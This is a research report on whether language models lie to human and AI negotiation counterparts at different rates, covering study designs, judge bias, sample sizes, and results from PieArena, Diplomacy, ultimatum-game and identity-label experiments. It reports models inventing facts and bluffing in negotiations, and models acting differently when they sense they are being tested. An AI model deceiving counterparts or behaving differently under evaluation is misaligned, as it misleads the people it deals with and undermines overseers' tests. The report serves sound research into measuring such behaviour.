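# Do language models deceive human and AI negotiation counterparts differently?

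## What counts as deception in a negotiation, and how can two kinds of counterpart be compared?

Language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now negotiate prices and contract terms with people and with other models. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) lists procurement, dispute resolution and customer service among the jobs these systems are taking on. Like human negotiators, models sometimes make false statements or withhold information that the other side would want to know.

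Whether models deceive people more than they deceive other models matters in practice, because most of the evidence on negotiating models comes from games between models, which cost less to run than studies with people. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark, includes more than 25,000 negotiations between models and 167 sessions involving people. If models treat both kinds of counterpart alike, tests between models are a fair guide to how customers will fare. If they don't, a model could pass every such test and still mislead people, or it could look worse in testing than it is in use.

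Deception is common in negotiations between people. *Fifty Shades of Deception* (Gaspar, Methasani and Schweitzer, 2018), a review of the research, gives two reasons. Each side lacks information that the other holds, and people are bad at spotting lies, so a lie often works, at least in the short term.

### One sale in numbers

The seller of a used bicycle might accept any price of at least $40, while the buyer would pay up to $70. These limits are their reservation prices, the worst price at which each would still rather deal than walk away, and neither knows the other's. The $30 between the limits is the surplus, and the price they agree on divides it. At $55, each side gains $15.

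Suppose the two would ordinarily meet in the middle, at $55, but the seller falsely writes that somebody else has already offered $65. If the offer were real, the seller would have no reason to take less, so the seller's reservation price would rise to $65 and the surplus would shrink to $5. A buyer who believes the claim and splits that apparent surplus evenly pays $67.50. The lie moves $12.50 from the buyer to the seller, whose true limit is still $40 and who therefore gets $27.50 of the $30 surplus.

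The same lie can fail. If the seller claims to have a rival offer of $75, the buyer will walk away, and both sides lose a deal that would have suited them. Whether lying benefits the seller therefore depends on how likely the buyer is to believe the lie and on what the seller loses if it fails.

Experiments on models follow this pattern closely. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had models trade rice, soap and tinned tuna, with the two reservation prices drawn at random but always leaving some surplus. Zhu and colleagues call the surplus "the pie" and score each side by its share. In some of their cases, which involve several issues such as salary, start date and location, the two sides can also enlarge the pie by trading concessions.

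### Lies, omissions and hard bargaining

The claim about the $65 offer is a lie, meaning a statement that contradicts facts given in the speaker's instructions or private information. Gaspar and colleagues also require intent, as is usual when studying people, but this definition leaves it out because nobody can observe what a model intends. Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, but that text does not always reflect what produced the answer. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), an experiment in which AI agents divide up work on behalf of four employees, therefore defines deception by behaviour alone. It counts a concrete statement as a false claim when the agent's own information contradicts it and the agent uses it to get its way or to deflect a question. Experimenters can check this because they wrote the agent's information, but a company reading its own customer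 chats often has nothing comparable to check against.

The seller can also mislead without saying anything false. If the bicycle's frame has a crack, the seller might never mention it, or might write, truthfully, "I was offered $65 for it in the spring" and leave out that the bidder saw the crack and withdrew. Psychologists call the second tactic paltering, which *Artful Paltering* defines as "the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression". Both are misleading omissions, in which the seller makes no false statement but withholds or frames facts so that the buyer forms a false belief. Keeping quiet about the $40 limit is different because it leaves the buyer uncertain without creating a false belief.

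Opening at $95 is not a lie either, because an offer is a proposal that the buyer can refuse. Zhu and colleagues instruct the model that searches their transcripts for lies to count an invented approval from the boss or a false figure for one's own limit, but not an opinion, a vague phrase about a tight budget, or an outrageous offer by itself. The distinction matters because a negotiator may make an extreme opening offer out of ignorance rather than dishonesty. In the experiments of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, negotiators who did not know the other side's reservation price opened beyond it in about two thirds of trials, compared with 5 to 7% of trials when both sides knew both reservation prices.

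A bluff about one's own limit is an awkward case. A seller who would take $40 but writes, "I can't go below $60," is lying by the definition above, though many negotiators wouldn't mind. Gaspar and colleagues cite legal scholarship that treats such misstatements as so common that the other side should expect them, and studies in which people judged them more leniently than invented facts. American lawyers' professional rules go further. In an ethics column for the District of Columbia Bar, Hope C. Todd cites an official comment under which estimates of price and a party's intentions about settlement are ordinarily not statements of material fact. Thompson is stricter. In *Negotiation Tips*, Thompson writes that calling an offer final while knowing that it isn't is technically lying, and estimates that the claim is untrue about 90% of the time.

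Two studies of the same model can therefore report very different lie rates (the share of negotiations, or of messages, that contain a lie) and both be right. Either convention works for comparing counterparts if it is applied to both. It is still better to count bluffs about limits separately from invented facts. If a model bluffed to other models and invented rival bidders just as often when facing people, its total lie rate would be the same for both, even though it treated people worse.

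### Four comparisons

Suppose the bicycle seller is a language model, and a researcher wants to know whether it deceives people and machines differently. The researcher could run at least four experiments, and they would answer different questions.

The most literal comparison has the AI seller negotiate with a real person in half of the negotiations and with a model in the rest. This is the most realistic design, but it changes nearly everything at once. A person may type less, ask blunter questions and give up sooner, and any of these could alter how often the seller lies. Vaccaro and Curhan recommend holding the AI negotiator's persona constant and changing only the counterpart. They describe the evidence on how closely the two kinds of bargaining resemble each other as mixed. Having a model play the human is easier, but it is a poor substitute. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*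 (2026) reports the same scenarios with simulated users and with real ones. In one scenario, the effects of varying the AI's transparency almost completely reversed when the users were real people.

Changing only the identity label gives a much cleaner comparison. The prompt tells the seller that the buyer is a human or an AI, while the same model plays the buyer in both conditions, so any reliable difference must start with the label. This design cannot show how the seller would treat an actual person, whose replies would differ from those of a model labeled as human. A researcher can also combine the two designs by labeling real people and real models truthfully in some sessions and falsely in others, with the consent that such a study needs. This separates the effect of what the seller was told from the effect of who it actually negotiated with.

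A comparison of weak and strong models, in which the seller faces a less capable model and then one as capable as itself, includes no humans. Its results may not hold for people, although they are often applied to people on the reasoning that weak models and ordinary customers are both easy to fool. "Weak" covers several traits, and even between models the receiver matters a great deal. In one set of persuasion tests, with about 80 runs per pair, *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reports an effect of +0.39 when Gemini 3.1 tried to persuade GPT-5.4 Mini and −0.45 when it tried to persuade Claude Sonnet 4.6. A weak buyer may also overpay because it bargains badly, even if the seller never lies, so the seller's profit doesn't prove deception.

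The remaining comparison concerns the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf a negotiator acts. An AI buyer might be spending a pensioner's savings or play money in a simulation. A seller that avoids harming people could have reason to be honest in the first case but not the second, although the buyer is an AI in both. The label "AI" doesn't specify the principal, and if the seller assumes that no human is behind the buyer, its response to that assumption will look like a response to AI buyers in general. Experiments can distinguish the two by stating the principal in the prompt and varying it independently of the label.

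### What has to stay the same

Each of these comparisons can produce a gap in lie rates that has nothing to do with whether the counterpart is a human or an AI. Five causes of such gaps are especially important.

How often a seller lies depends partly on how many chances it gets. A seller whom nobody asks about other bidders may never need to invent one. *Curtailing Deception* (Schweitzer and Croson, 1999) reports an experiment with 74 pairs of human negotiators, in which direct questions sharply reduced lies of omission but may have increased outright false statements. If human buyers ask "has anyone else made an offer?" more often than AI buyers do, a seller equally willing to deceive both may tell people more lies and conceal less from them. The subject of the bargaining matters too. Zhu and colleagues measured lies per message, and the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini-high was 6.4% in negotiations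 over several issues and 46.8% in those over price alone. They suggest that price haggling leaves more room for stories that nobody can check. The seller's instructions can also change the result. In the workplace experiment of Taraz and colleagues, agents revealed their user's private preference in about 71% of cases when the prompt did not mention confidentiality and in about 1% when it strongly demanded it. A fair comparison therefore uses the same scenarios and the same seller's prompt throughout, and has the buyer ask the same direct questions at the same points.

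A longer negotiation is also more likely to contain a lie simply because it has more rounds. Suppose the seller lies at random in one round out of ten, regardless of the counterpart. A two-round negotiation then contains at least one lie 19% of the time, and a five-round negotiation 41% of the time. Gaps of about that size occur in practice. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that, under the same six-round limit, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, closed its deals with itself after 2.3 to 2.8 rounds on average, while Claude Opus 4.7 took 4.6 to 4.8. People may also talk more to one kind of partner than to the other. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a romance-scam experiment in which participants chatted with both a human and a model posing as one, and sent 70 to 80% of their messages to the model. Counting lies per message removes most of this distortion, but not all of it if lies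 cluster at the opening or just before the deal, so fixing the number of rounds is safer.

Human and AI buyers may also differ in tone. In studies reviewed by Gaspar and colleagues, human negotiators deceived more when they saw the encounter as competitive, and Schweitzer and Croson found that solidarity between the parties curbed deception. If models trained on human writing behave similarly, they will lie less to a courteous AI buyer than to a curt human one simply because of the difference in tone. Vaccaro and Curhan propose fixing an AI negotiator's warmth and dominance at set points on numerical scales. This can't be done with a person, but a researcher could pass every buyer's message through one rewriting model so that the seller reads the same tone from both kinds of buyer. Doing so would make the human condition less lifelike.

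The choice of judge may be the largest of the five hazards. Reading thousands of transcripts by hand is slow, so researchers usually have another language model score them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had three models score the same 640 trials for honesty on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 means outright lies. GPT-5.2 gave a 0 to 3% of the sellers, GLM 5.2 to 13% and Claude Fable 5 to 25%. If Claude Fable 5 scored a study of human counterparts and GPT-5.2 scored a study of AI counterparts, outright lying would appear about eight times as common with humans, even if the sellers had behaved identically.

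Judges also agree poorly on which negotiators lied. Across the eight judges that Zhu and colleagues tried, Krippendorff's alpha for lies was 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The correlation between the judges' lie counts and those of two human annotators ranged from 0.21 to 0.76. GPT judges found more lies in GPT models than other judges found in the same transcripts, while Grok and Claude judges found fewer in models from their own families. Using the same judge for both human and AI counterparts cancels much of its harshness or leniency. This doesn't help if the judge can see who the counterpart was and rates lying to a person as better or worse than lying to an AI, so researchers should remove the counterpart's label from the transcript before scoring. If the text still reveals that the counterpart is human, the only real check is to have people read a sample.

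Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, is the hardest to control. Taraz and colleagues report that their agents often remarked on it in their reasoning. A model that takes the negotiation for a test might behave unusually well, or might conclude that lying harms nobody. Either reaction would create a false difference if one condition looked more like a test than the other. This could easily happen, because a real customer's typing errors and digressions may make a negotiation look genuine, while a prompt announcing that "your counterpart is a human" may look staged, since real customers seldom come with such an announcement. Researchers can search the seller's reasoning for remarks about testing and compare their frequency in the two conditions, but the makers of several leading models do not release the raw reasoning, and a model may recognise a test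 without writing so. Discarding the runs that contain such remarks doesn't solve the problem either, because the runs left in each condition may then differ in other ways.

### How many negotiations it takes

Even a perfectly controlled experiment can miss a real difference, or find a spurious one, if it is too small. Suppose a model lies in 30% of negotiations with one kind of counterpart and in 40% with the other. The usual standard for a study is a 5% risk of announcing a difference where none exists (a two-sided test) and an 80% chance, called power, of detecting the difference if it is there. For two lie rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number of negotiations needed in each condition is

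n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.30 and 0.40, the squared bracket is about 3.56, and dividing by 0.01 gives 356 negotiations per condition, or 712 in all. The number needed depends mainly on the gap between the two rates. Distinguishing 30% from 50% takes 93 negotiations per condition, while distinguishing it from 35% takes 1,377.

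Many experiments are far smaller. Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran 80 trials per model in each condition, which was enough for their purposes. But for a yes-or-no count of lies with a starting rate of 30%, a sample that size would reliably detect only a gap of at least about 22 percentage points. Studies with people are smaller still. Zhu and colleagues set their business students a hiring exercise, and the main analysis rests on 40 sessions. They calculate that these gave an 85% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference in surplus between student and model. A difference in lie rates is harder to detect. With 40 negotiations per condition, the rate would have to rise from 30% to about 61% to be detected reliably, so a null result would be very weak evidence that the rates are the same.

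Sessions with human counterparts cost more than sessions with models, so a researcher can save money by running fewer of them and more with models. With four model sessions for every human one, roughly 220 human sessions give the same statistical power as 356 of each kind. Even 220 is more than the 144 sessions between students and models in all of *PieArena*.

The formula assumes that negotiations are independent, but often they are not, which raises the required sample size. Taraz and colleagues warn that the agents in a single run influence one another, so two agents in one conversation do not count as two separate observations. Repeating a scenario causes a milder form of the same problem. If each condition uses its own scenarios, with eight negotiations per scenario, and results within a scenario correlate at 0.1, the required sample size grows by a factor of 1.7, to about 605. Using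 the same scenarios in both conditions avoids most of that increase.

The other complication is that the judge makes mistakes, which shrink the measured difference even when the error rates are the same for both kinds of counterpart. If a judge catches three quarters of the negotiations containing a lie and wrongly flags a tenth of the honest ones, true rates of 30% and 40% would be measured as 29.5% and 36%. The gap would shrink from 10 points to 6.5, and detecting it would take 818 negotiations per condition instead of 356.

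## Do language models deceive people less when they bargain with them?

The evidence does not yet answer this question, because no study found so far compares how often one model lies to people and to other models in the same scenario. The closest evidence comes from PieArena, in which business students bargained with GPT-5, and from the board game Diplomacy, in which people and AI agents have made each other non-binding promises. Other experiments suggest that people act differently when they believe their opponent is a machine. That would complicate even a well-measured difference in lie rates, because the model would be responding to different behavior.

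### GPT-5 against business students

Zhu and colleagues ran two exercises with students at the end of negotiation courses at an elite American business school, both using OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5. In the simpler exercise, *Main Street*, each student sold a property to GPT-5, with price as the only issue and a surplus of $200,000 to divide. They exchanged free-form messages for up to six rounds, and neither had access to the other's payoffs. In about half of the sessions, GPT-5 worked only from its role instructions and the conversation. In the rest, before each message, it also privately summarised the offers so far and guessed what the student cared about, then planned its next move in a second private step.

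Of the 89 sessions, 82 ended in a deal. The main analysis uses 68 of those deals, which the researchers drew at random so that each version of GPT-5 spoke first in half of its sessions. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus on average, or about $120,600 to the student's $79,400. Its share was 58.1% without the planning steps and 62.4% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Analyzing only deals makes sense for measuring how the two sides split the surplus, but a study of deception would also need the failed sessions, since a bluff that goes too far tends to end in no deal.

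GPT-5 always played the buyer, which makes its lead harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues studied a similar price negotiation between models, over a contractor's quote, and estimated how much each role was worth regardless of the players' skill. Their estimate implies that one role would get about 60% of the surplus between equally skilled models. If buyers had a similar advantage in *Main Street*, it could account for most of GPT-5's lead. Sessions of *Main Street* between two students would have shown how sellers normally do, but the student pairs in the study played a different exercise.

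The other exercise, *Hire Talent*, was a seven-issue job negotiation that students completed at home as their final assignment. GPT-5 always used the planning steps, and students were randomly assigned to play recruiter or candidate. They had just been coached on trading concessions across issues. In the 40 deals of the main analysis, the students took 53.8% of the surplus and GPT-5 took 46.2%. The 95% confidence interval for the students' share runs from 44.5% to 62.9%, so the data are consistent with a modest advantage for either side. Zhu and colleagues conclude only that they have no evidence of a medium or larger difference.

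These students were probably harder to take advantage of than most customers, because they had spent a semester learning to negotiate. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which trained students did about as well as professionals. But little money depended on the price a student got, since the rewards were course credit, feedback and a lottery for a $200 prize. The researchers respond that a review of 74 experiments found that training affects bargaining more than payment does. That is a reasonable defence of the results on surplus, but it is less reassuring about honesty, because a seller with little to lose may not bother to question a doubtful claim.

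None of these figures measures deception, because hard bargaining can win a large share without lying. In the planning step, GPT-5 was instructed to use several legitimate tactics: making ambitious early offers, trading away whatever mattered little to it, and holding the other side to any better offer they had already made.

Some evidence also suggests that lying alone would not have produced the result in *Main Street*. Zhu and colleagues examined 3,270 deals between models in negotiations over several issues, and estimated how the split of the surplus varied with the difference between the two sides' lie rates. By that estimate, a negotiator who lied in every message to an honest opponent would gain about 3.2 percentage points of the surplus. GPT-5's lead over an even split was 10.3 points, so constant lying would explain less than a third of it. This is a rough guide at best, because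 the estimate is a correlation from a different kind of negotiation, and students may believe claims that a model would ignore.

Zhu and colleagues report lie rates only for play between models, where GPT-5 lied in about 23% of its messages. For the student sessions, they report deals and surplus. Much of the data needed for a direct comparison already exists, because GPT-5 played *Hire Talent* against both students and models. The website saved a full transcript of each student session, and the model that searches for lies needs only the transcript and the two sides' instructions. Under the benchmark's schedule, GPT-5 played the exercise 144 times against twelve other models, using the same planning steps as it did against students.

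Researchers could therefore compare how often GPT-5 told at least one lie in sessions with students and in sessions with models. With 55 student sessions and 144 model sessions, the comparison would be about as sensitive as one with 80 of each, so it could miss a gap smaller than about 22 percentage points. They would have to confirm that GPT-5 received the same instructions in both groups, including any description of its counterpart. They would also learn how often students lied to GPT-5, since the judge scores both sides of each transcript.

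### Promises in Diplomacy

A different kind of evidence comes from the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for 34 supply centres. A player needs 18 to win. Before each turn, players negotiate privately in pairs, and then they all reveal their moves at once. They can break any promise, so a large part of the skill is judging whom to believe.

CICERO, which Meta presented in 2022, combined a language model with a planning system that chose its moves. It played the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation, at a human level. In 2024, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan of the University of Maryland and others had people play with CICERO in about two dozen games and examined deception by both sides. CICERO consistently outplayed the people through strategy, but had difficulty deceiving and persuading them.

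An agent can fail to deceive because it lacks the skill, and CICERO was a specialist with a far weaker language model than the chatbots of 2026. Its messages to people therefore don't show that AI negotiators deceive people less than they deceive other AIs. To find out whether CICERO held back with people, a researcher would also have to score the messages it sent to copies of itself. Diplomacy suits that comparison unusually well because, when several people and several copies of an agent share a board, the agent writes privately to both kinds of counterpart in the same game and with the same goal.

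Later work has used CICERO to detect lies. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, started from CICERO's ability to estimate how well each player will do after any combination of moves. Suppose that Austria asks Italy to make a certain move and promises one in return. If Austria is lying, three quantities should be high:

bait = Italy's reward if it does as asked and Austria keeps the promise − Italy's reward if it sticks to its own plan and Austria keeps the promise

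switch = Italy's reward if it does as asked and Austria keeps the promise − Italy's reward if it does as asked and Austria breaks the promise

edge = Austria's reward from breaking the promise if Italy does as asked − Austria's reward from the same move if Italy sticks to its own plan

The offer tempts Italy, but accepting it exposes Italy to a betrayal that benefits Austria. Say Italy can expect a reward of 7 if both sides do as agreed, 5 if it ignores the request, and 3 if it complies and Austria betrays it. The bait is then 2 (7 − 5) and the switch is 4 (7 − 3). If the betrayal brings Austria 6 when Italy complies and 4 when it doesn't, the edge is 2 (6 − 4).

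The same reasoning applies to a sale. In the bicycle example, the edge is the $12.50 that the seller gained by inventing a rival offer. An experimenter who has set both reservation prices can calculate that gain whether the buyer is a person or a model. The calculation doesn't depend on writing style, so it usefully supplements a judge that reads transcripts and might react differently to human prose. It cannot replace the judge, because a tempting and risky offer may still be sincere.

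Wongkamjan and Wang's team trained a small classifier on the three quantities and the wording of each message, using twelve games between people in which the players had marked which of their own messages were lies. In a test on 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies, 95% of the messages the classifier flagged were lies, though this figure doesn't account for the lies it missed. The researchers also asked Llama 3.1-8B, a small general-purpose model from 2024, to judge messages directly, and it flagged nearly half of them as deceptive. If a judge flagged 500 of the 1,000 messages, at most 16% of its accusations would be correct, even if it caught every lie. Current models are better judges, but a study of human transcripts would still need to check for false accusations before drawing conclusions from its lie rate.

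The same twelve games illustrate why the missing comparison should not be pieced together from separate studies. The players marked 842 of their 17,289 messages as lies, or 4.9%, compared with GPT-5's 23% in PieArena. But the players labelled their own messages and knew what they had intended, while PieArena's judge relied on the negotiators' instructions and counted bluffs about limits, which a person might not label as lies. The games also differ in what players can lie about and how long they have to live with the consequences.

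Researchers who study deception in other games have noticed the same gap. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment with a text version of Among Us, in which a few secret impostors try to pass as ordinary crew members. Llama 3.2 controlled every player. For future work, the paper proposes games that mix people with AI agents, to test how well the agents deceive and detect deception.

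### People bargain differently with machines

If someone ran the missing experiment and found that GPT-5 lied to students less often than to other models, GPT-5 might have been more careful with people, or the students might have given it fewer reasons to lie. The second explanation is plausible because people and models bargain differently, even when they start from the same position.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a three-player trading game. Every player valued green chips at $0.50 but had private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for chips of other colours. A player who valued blue chips at $0.20 could therefore sell them at a profit to somebody who valued them at $0.90. Each player proposed three trades, which the other two could accept or refuse. The researchers recruited 216 people, who kept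 their gains as real money, and then gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, the same starting positions. People played only with other people, and each model played only with copies of itself.

In the medium-difficulty version, the human groups achieved 59% of the highest possible gain from trade and the models 62%. The models made cautious offers that left a good profit for the other side, and their counterparts usually accepted. People proposed trades that looked fairer by the usual norms but were refused more often. Players could only make offers and reply to them, not argue about them, so the game could not reveal any difference in lying. The results do suggest that people will refuse a model's offers more often than copies of the model do.

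After a refusal, a model has reason to try persuading again, and in a negotiation with free text it may invent a cost or a rival buyer. A model could then lie to people more often over a whole negotiation without being more likely to lie at any given point. This is an inference from the trading game, which used old models. Qian and colleagues also tried two newer ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but neither could reliably propose valid trades. Stronger models may bargain less timidly with one another than GPT-4o did.

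People also change their play when they know they are facing a model. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students in a laboratory play a guessing game. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. If everybody guessed at random, the average would be about 50 and a good guess would be around 33. If the others work that out too, a better guess is 22, and each further step of this reasoning lowers it again. Players who expect everybody to reason this way to the end choose zero.

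Each student played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.004). Half of the students guessed lower against the models, by 18 points on average. Much of the drop came from students who switched to zero, mostly those who had shown in other tasks that they understood the game best. They explained their choice by citing the models' ability to reason. Some also expected the models to cooperate, which makes sense here because three players who all choose zero share the prize.

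The students' expectations were wrong. The versions that Barak and Costa-Gomes used, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, had both chosen 50, which showed no strategic reasoning. The mistake did not hurt the students' results, since any guess below 50 beats two guesses of 50, but in a negotiation a mistaken belief about the other side can lead to a worse deal. Because the students always faced the models after several rounds of thinking about the game, some of the drop may also reflect practice.

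The students' two expectations could lead buyers to behave in opposite ways. A buyer who expects an AI seller to be coldly calculating may treat its claims as tactics and press for evidence, while one who expects it to cooperate may trust its claims and ask few questions. If models react to direct questions as Schweitzer and Croson's human negotiators did, the trusting buyer would hear fewer outright lies but miss more of what the seller conceals. A study that counted only false statements would then make the model look more honest with people, even though they were misled just as much.

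People may also be more willing to bluff a machine than a person, since there is nobody to offend. A model that hears more bluffs might bluff more itself, or it might become more guarded and say less. The invitation told the students in PieArena that they would be negotiating with an AI. Their transcripts could therefore be used to measure how often people lie to a model they know is an AI and to see what GPT-5 did next, but not to tell how the same students would have treated GPT-5 if they had thought it was human.

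Transcripts allow a closer comparison than an overall lie rate does. A researcher can look for moments when a student and a model ask GPT-5 the same question, such as "Is that the most you can pay?" GPT-5 must then disclose its limit, decline to answer or lie. Comparing only those replies removes the difference in how often each kind of counterpart asks. The tone and history of the conversation would still vary, and 55 student sessions might contain too few matching questions for a firm conclusion. But if GPT-5 lied to students and models at different rates when asked the same question, that would be much better evidence that it treats them differently than a gap in the total number of lies.

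## Do models make different offers when told the other side is a human or an AI?

In bargaining experiments so far, most models offer more money to a counterpart described as a person than to one described as an AI, although the gap varies widely and a few models do the opposite. These experiments change only the identity label, so the way real people write and bargain cannot explain the gap. But they measure generosity, which does not reliably predict honesty.

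### Dividing $100

Most of this evidence comes from the ultimatum game, which reduces bargaining to a single offer. A proposer has $100 and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts an offer of $30, the proposer keeps $70. If the responder refuses, both get nothing.

A responder who cares only about money should accept even $1, and a proposer who expects this should offer $1 and keep $99. People rarely play that way. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) cites human experiments in which proposers offered slightly more than 40% on average, and an even split was the most common offer. Responders often refuse offers below 20%, even though refusing costs them money. The smallest offer a responder will accept works like a reservation price. The proposer has to guess it, and might reasonably guess differently for a person and for a machine.

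### Offers under each label

Araujo and Uhlig had six models play this game. Five were small enough to run on a laptop, and the sixth was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, so all of them are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. The prompt described the responder as either a person or another AI model. In half of the prompts, the model divided money between itself and the responder, and in the rest, a user asked for advice on dividing the user's own money. The stakes were $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The researchers ran each combination at least 50 times per model, starting afresh each time.

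The table shows what percentage of $100 each model offered, calculated from the regression in which Araujo and Uhlig let the effect of the labels vary with the stakes.

| Model | Playing for itself, against an AI | Playing for itself, against a person | Advising a user, against an AI | Advising a user, against a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 38 | 50 | 10 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35 | 17 | 28 | 1 |
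| GPT-5 mini | 8 | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56 | 82 | 50 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97 | 86 | 4 | 12 |
| Mistral 7B | 54 | 71 | 64 | 65 |

When playing for themselves, four of the six models offered more to a person than to an AI, while Gemma and the larger Llama offered less. The gaps depended heavily on the amount of money being divided. By the same regression, DeepSeek offered a person about half at every stake, but its offer to another AI fell from 54% of $10 to 6% of $10,000. Gemma offered an AI more than a person when dividing $10 (50% versus 11%), but less when dividing $10,000 (5% versus 29%).

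For some models, offers depended more on whom the model was representing than on whether the other side was a human or an AI. The larger Llama offered another AI nearly everything when playing for itself and almost nothing when advising a user. One possible reason is that nobody loses anything when a model gives away its own imaginary money. But the model was also making a decision in one case and giving advice in the other, which could explain the difference too.

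Araujo and Uhlig sort these offers into three modes. In "Spock mode", named after the Star Trek character, the model keeps as much as it can, as GPT-5 mini usually did. In "human mode", it makes roughly even splits and refuses low offers, as people do. In "altruistic mode", it gives away well over half. The same model can switch modes, as the larger Llama did between Spock and altruistic mode depending on whose money it was dividing.

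### Do models give up more money when facing people?

Araujo and Uhlig also report that proposers generally lost a larger share of their possible payoff when the responder was human. Much of this loss came from offers that were too low, rather than from generosity.

For this calculation, Araujo and Uhlig assume that human responders reject any offer below 25%, and that AI responders reject any offer below the smallest share the same model said it would accept in that role. With $100 at stake and a human responder, the proposer does best by offering $25 and keeping $75. A proposer who offers $50 gives up $25, a third of that best result. An offer of $17 counts as rejected, so the proposer gives up the full $75.

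When GPT-5 mini played for itself, its loss rose from about 8% against AIs to 60% against people. It offered people more, but many of those offers were still below the cutoff assumed for people. Gemma's loss rose from 65% to 80% for a similar reason. Assuming a lower cutoff for people would reduce these losses even if the models' offers stayed the same.

The loss was clearly higher against people in seven of the ten comparisons with figures for both labels, which cover five models in each role. DeepSeek was a strong exception when advising a user. Its loss was 100% against AIs, where its offers were too low for DeepSeek itself to accept, but 31% against people, where it proposed roughly even splits. The offers are more reliable evidence of a label effect than the losses, because calculating the losses requires guessing who would have refused.

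### The label effect in consumer chatbots

In *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, Gyun Cheol Gu (2026) repeated the experiment with chatbots that the public uses: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. The study used the same four stakes and the same four pairings, with a human or an AI as proposer and a human or an AI as responder. It collected 6,832 offers.

The offers were no longer extreme, with all five chatbots averaging between 30% and 47%, close to what people offer. But the label still affected offers, and did so more consistently. Every chatbot offered more when the responder was human, by 4 to 25 percentage points, whereas Gemma and the larger Llama had done the opposite.

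The results for responders replicated less well. All of Gu's chatbots demanded more when deciding for a human than when deciding for themselves, by 11 to 26 points, whereas five of the six models in the original experiment demanded less. The finding about offers is therefore a more reliable guide to how a new model will behave than the finding about demands.

Gu suggests that training on human feedback has led these chatbots to behave as if they were human. Gu's evidence is that they offered people more even when no human principal stood to benefit. This rules out simple loyalty to a user, but a chatbot could also offer people more because it predicts that they will refuse low offers.

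It is also unclear whether a model imitating people would favour humans over machines. In *Ultimatum bargaining*, Ozkes and Hanaki (2024) report that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, though they gave up more money when the algorithm's earnings went to a human. In other experiments, described in PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026), people offered less when they knew ChatGPT was making the other side's decisions.

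### What do models assume when the prompt gives no label?

Many real prompts don't specify who is on the other side, and it would be useful to know what a model assumes in that case. The closest evidence comes from *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), which studied coordination games. In one version, a model gives an answer, such as the name of a city, and earns a reward only if another player independently gives the same answer. In another, it earns the reward only if the two answers differ. The standard prompt described the other player as "another LLM", while alternative prompts described it as "another person" or as a person using an identical copy of the model.

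The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the reasoning of the 16 models and classify what each seemed to believe about the other player. The categories included a human, an AI, a copy of the model and "not mentioned". Models tended to describe the other player as an LLM or a human according to what the prompt had told them. But "not mentioned" was among the most common classifications whatever the prompt said, so models often reasoned without referring to the other player's identity.

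The labels also had little effect on the answers. In each game, the rate at which two copies of a model agreed changed by about one percentage point when the other player was called a person instead of an LLM. Changing the reward had a far larger effect. Copies agreed 72% of the time when the game rewarded matching answers and 27% when it rewarded different ones. A model can therefore register a label without changing its behavior much.

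This study cannot show whether models treat an unidentified opponent as a human or an AI by default, because even its standard prompt described the other player as an LLM. The ultimatum game could test this if the prompt described the opponent only as "another player". DeepSeek, playing for itself with $10,000, offered about 50% to a person and 6% to an AI, so an offer near either figure would suggest which default it was using. An offer in between would be harder to interpret.

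A few anecdotal remarks suggest that models can overlook a label identifying the other player. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play a game in which each decides how many points to put into a shared pool. The prompt described the other player either as "another AI agent" or by the model's own name. In one round with the name, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it had only just noticed the name and inferred that its opponent was an AI, not a human. Such remarks are too rare to show what models assume by default. Claude used the word "human" in 35 of 18,000 rounds, and at least some of those mentions referred to whoever had sent the rules.

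The same experiments are more useful as a warning that prompt wording can affect the results. In the first version, using the model's own name changed average contributions by as much as 4.2 points out of 10. The largest change fell to 1.3 points after the researchers rephrased the prompts, stopped repeating the rules every round and stopped asking for reasoning. Araujo and Uhlig used one wording for each pairing, so some of the differences between their models may reflect how the prompt was phrased.

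### Is a higher offer a sign of goodwill?

A proposer might offer a person more out of concern for people, or only because it expects people to refuse low offers. Identity labels can change a model's expectations. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) gave 28 models the guessing game that Barak and Costa-Gomes gave their students, in which players guess lower if they expect their opponents to reason further. Each model played 50 times against opponents described as humans and 50 times against "other AI models". Twenty-one of the models guessed significantly lower against AIs, typically guessing 20 against humans and 0 against AIs.

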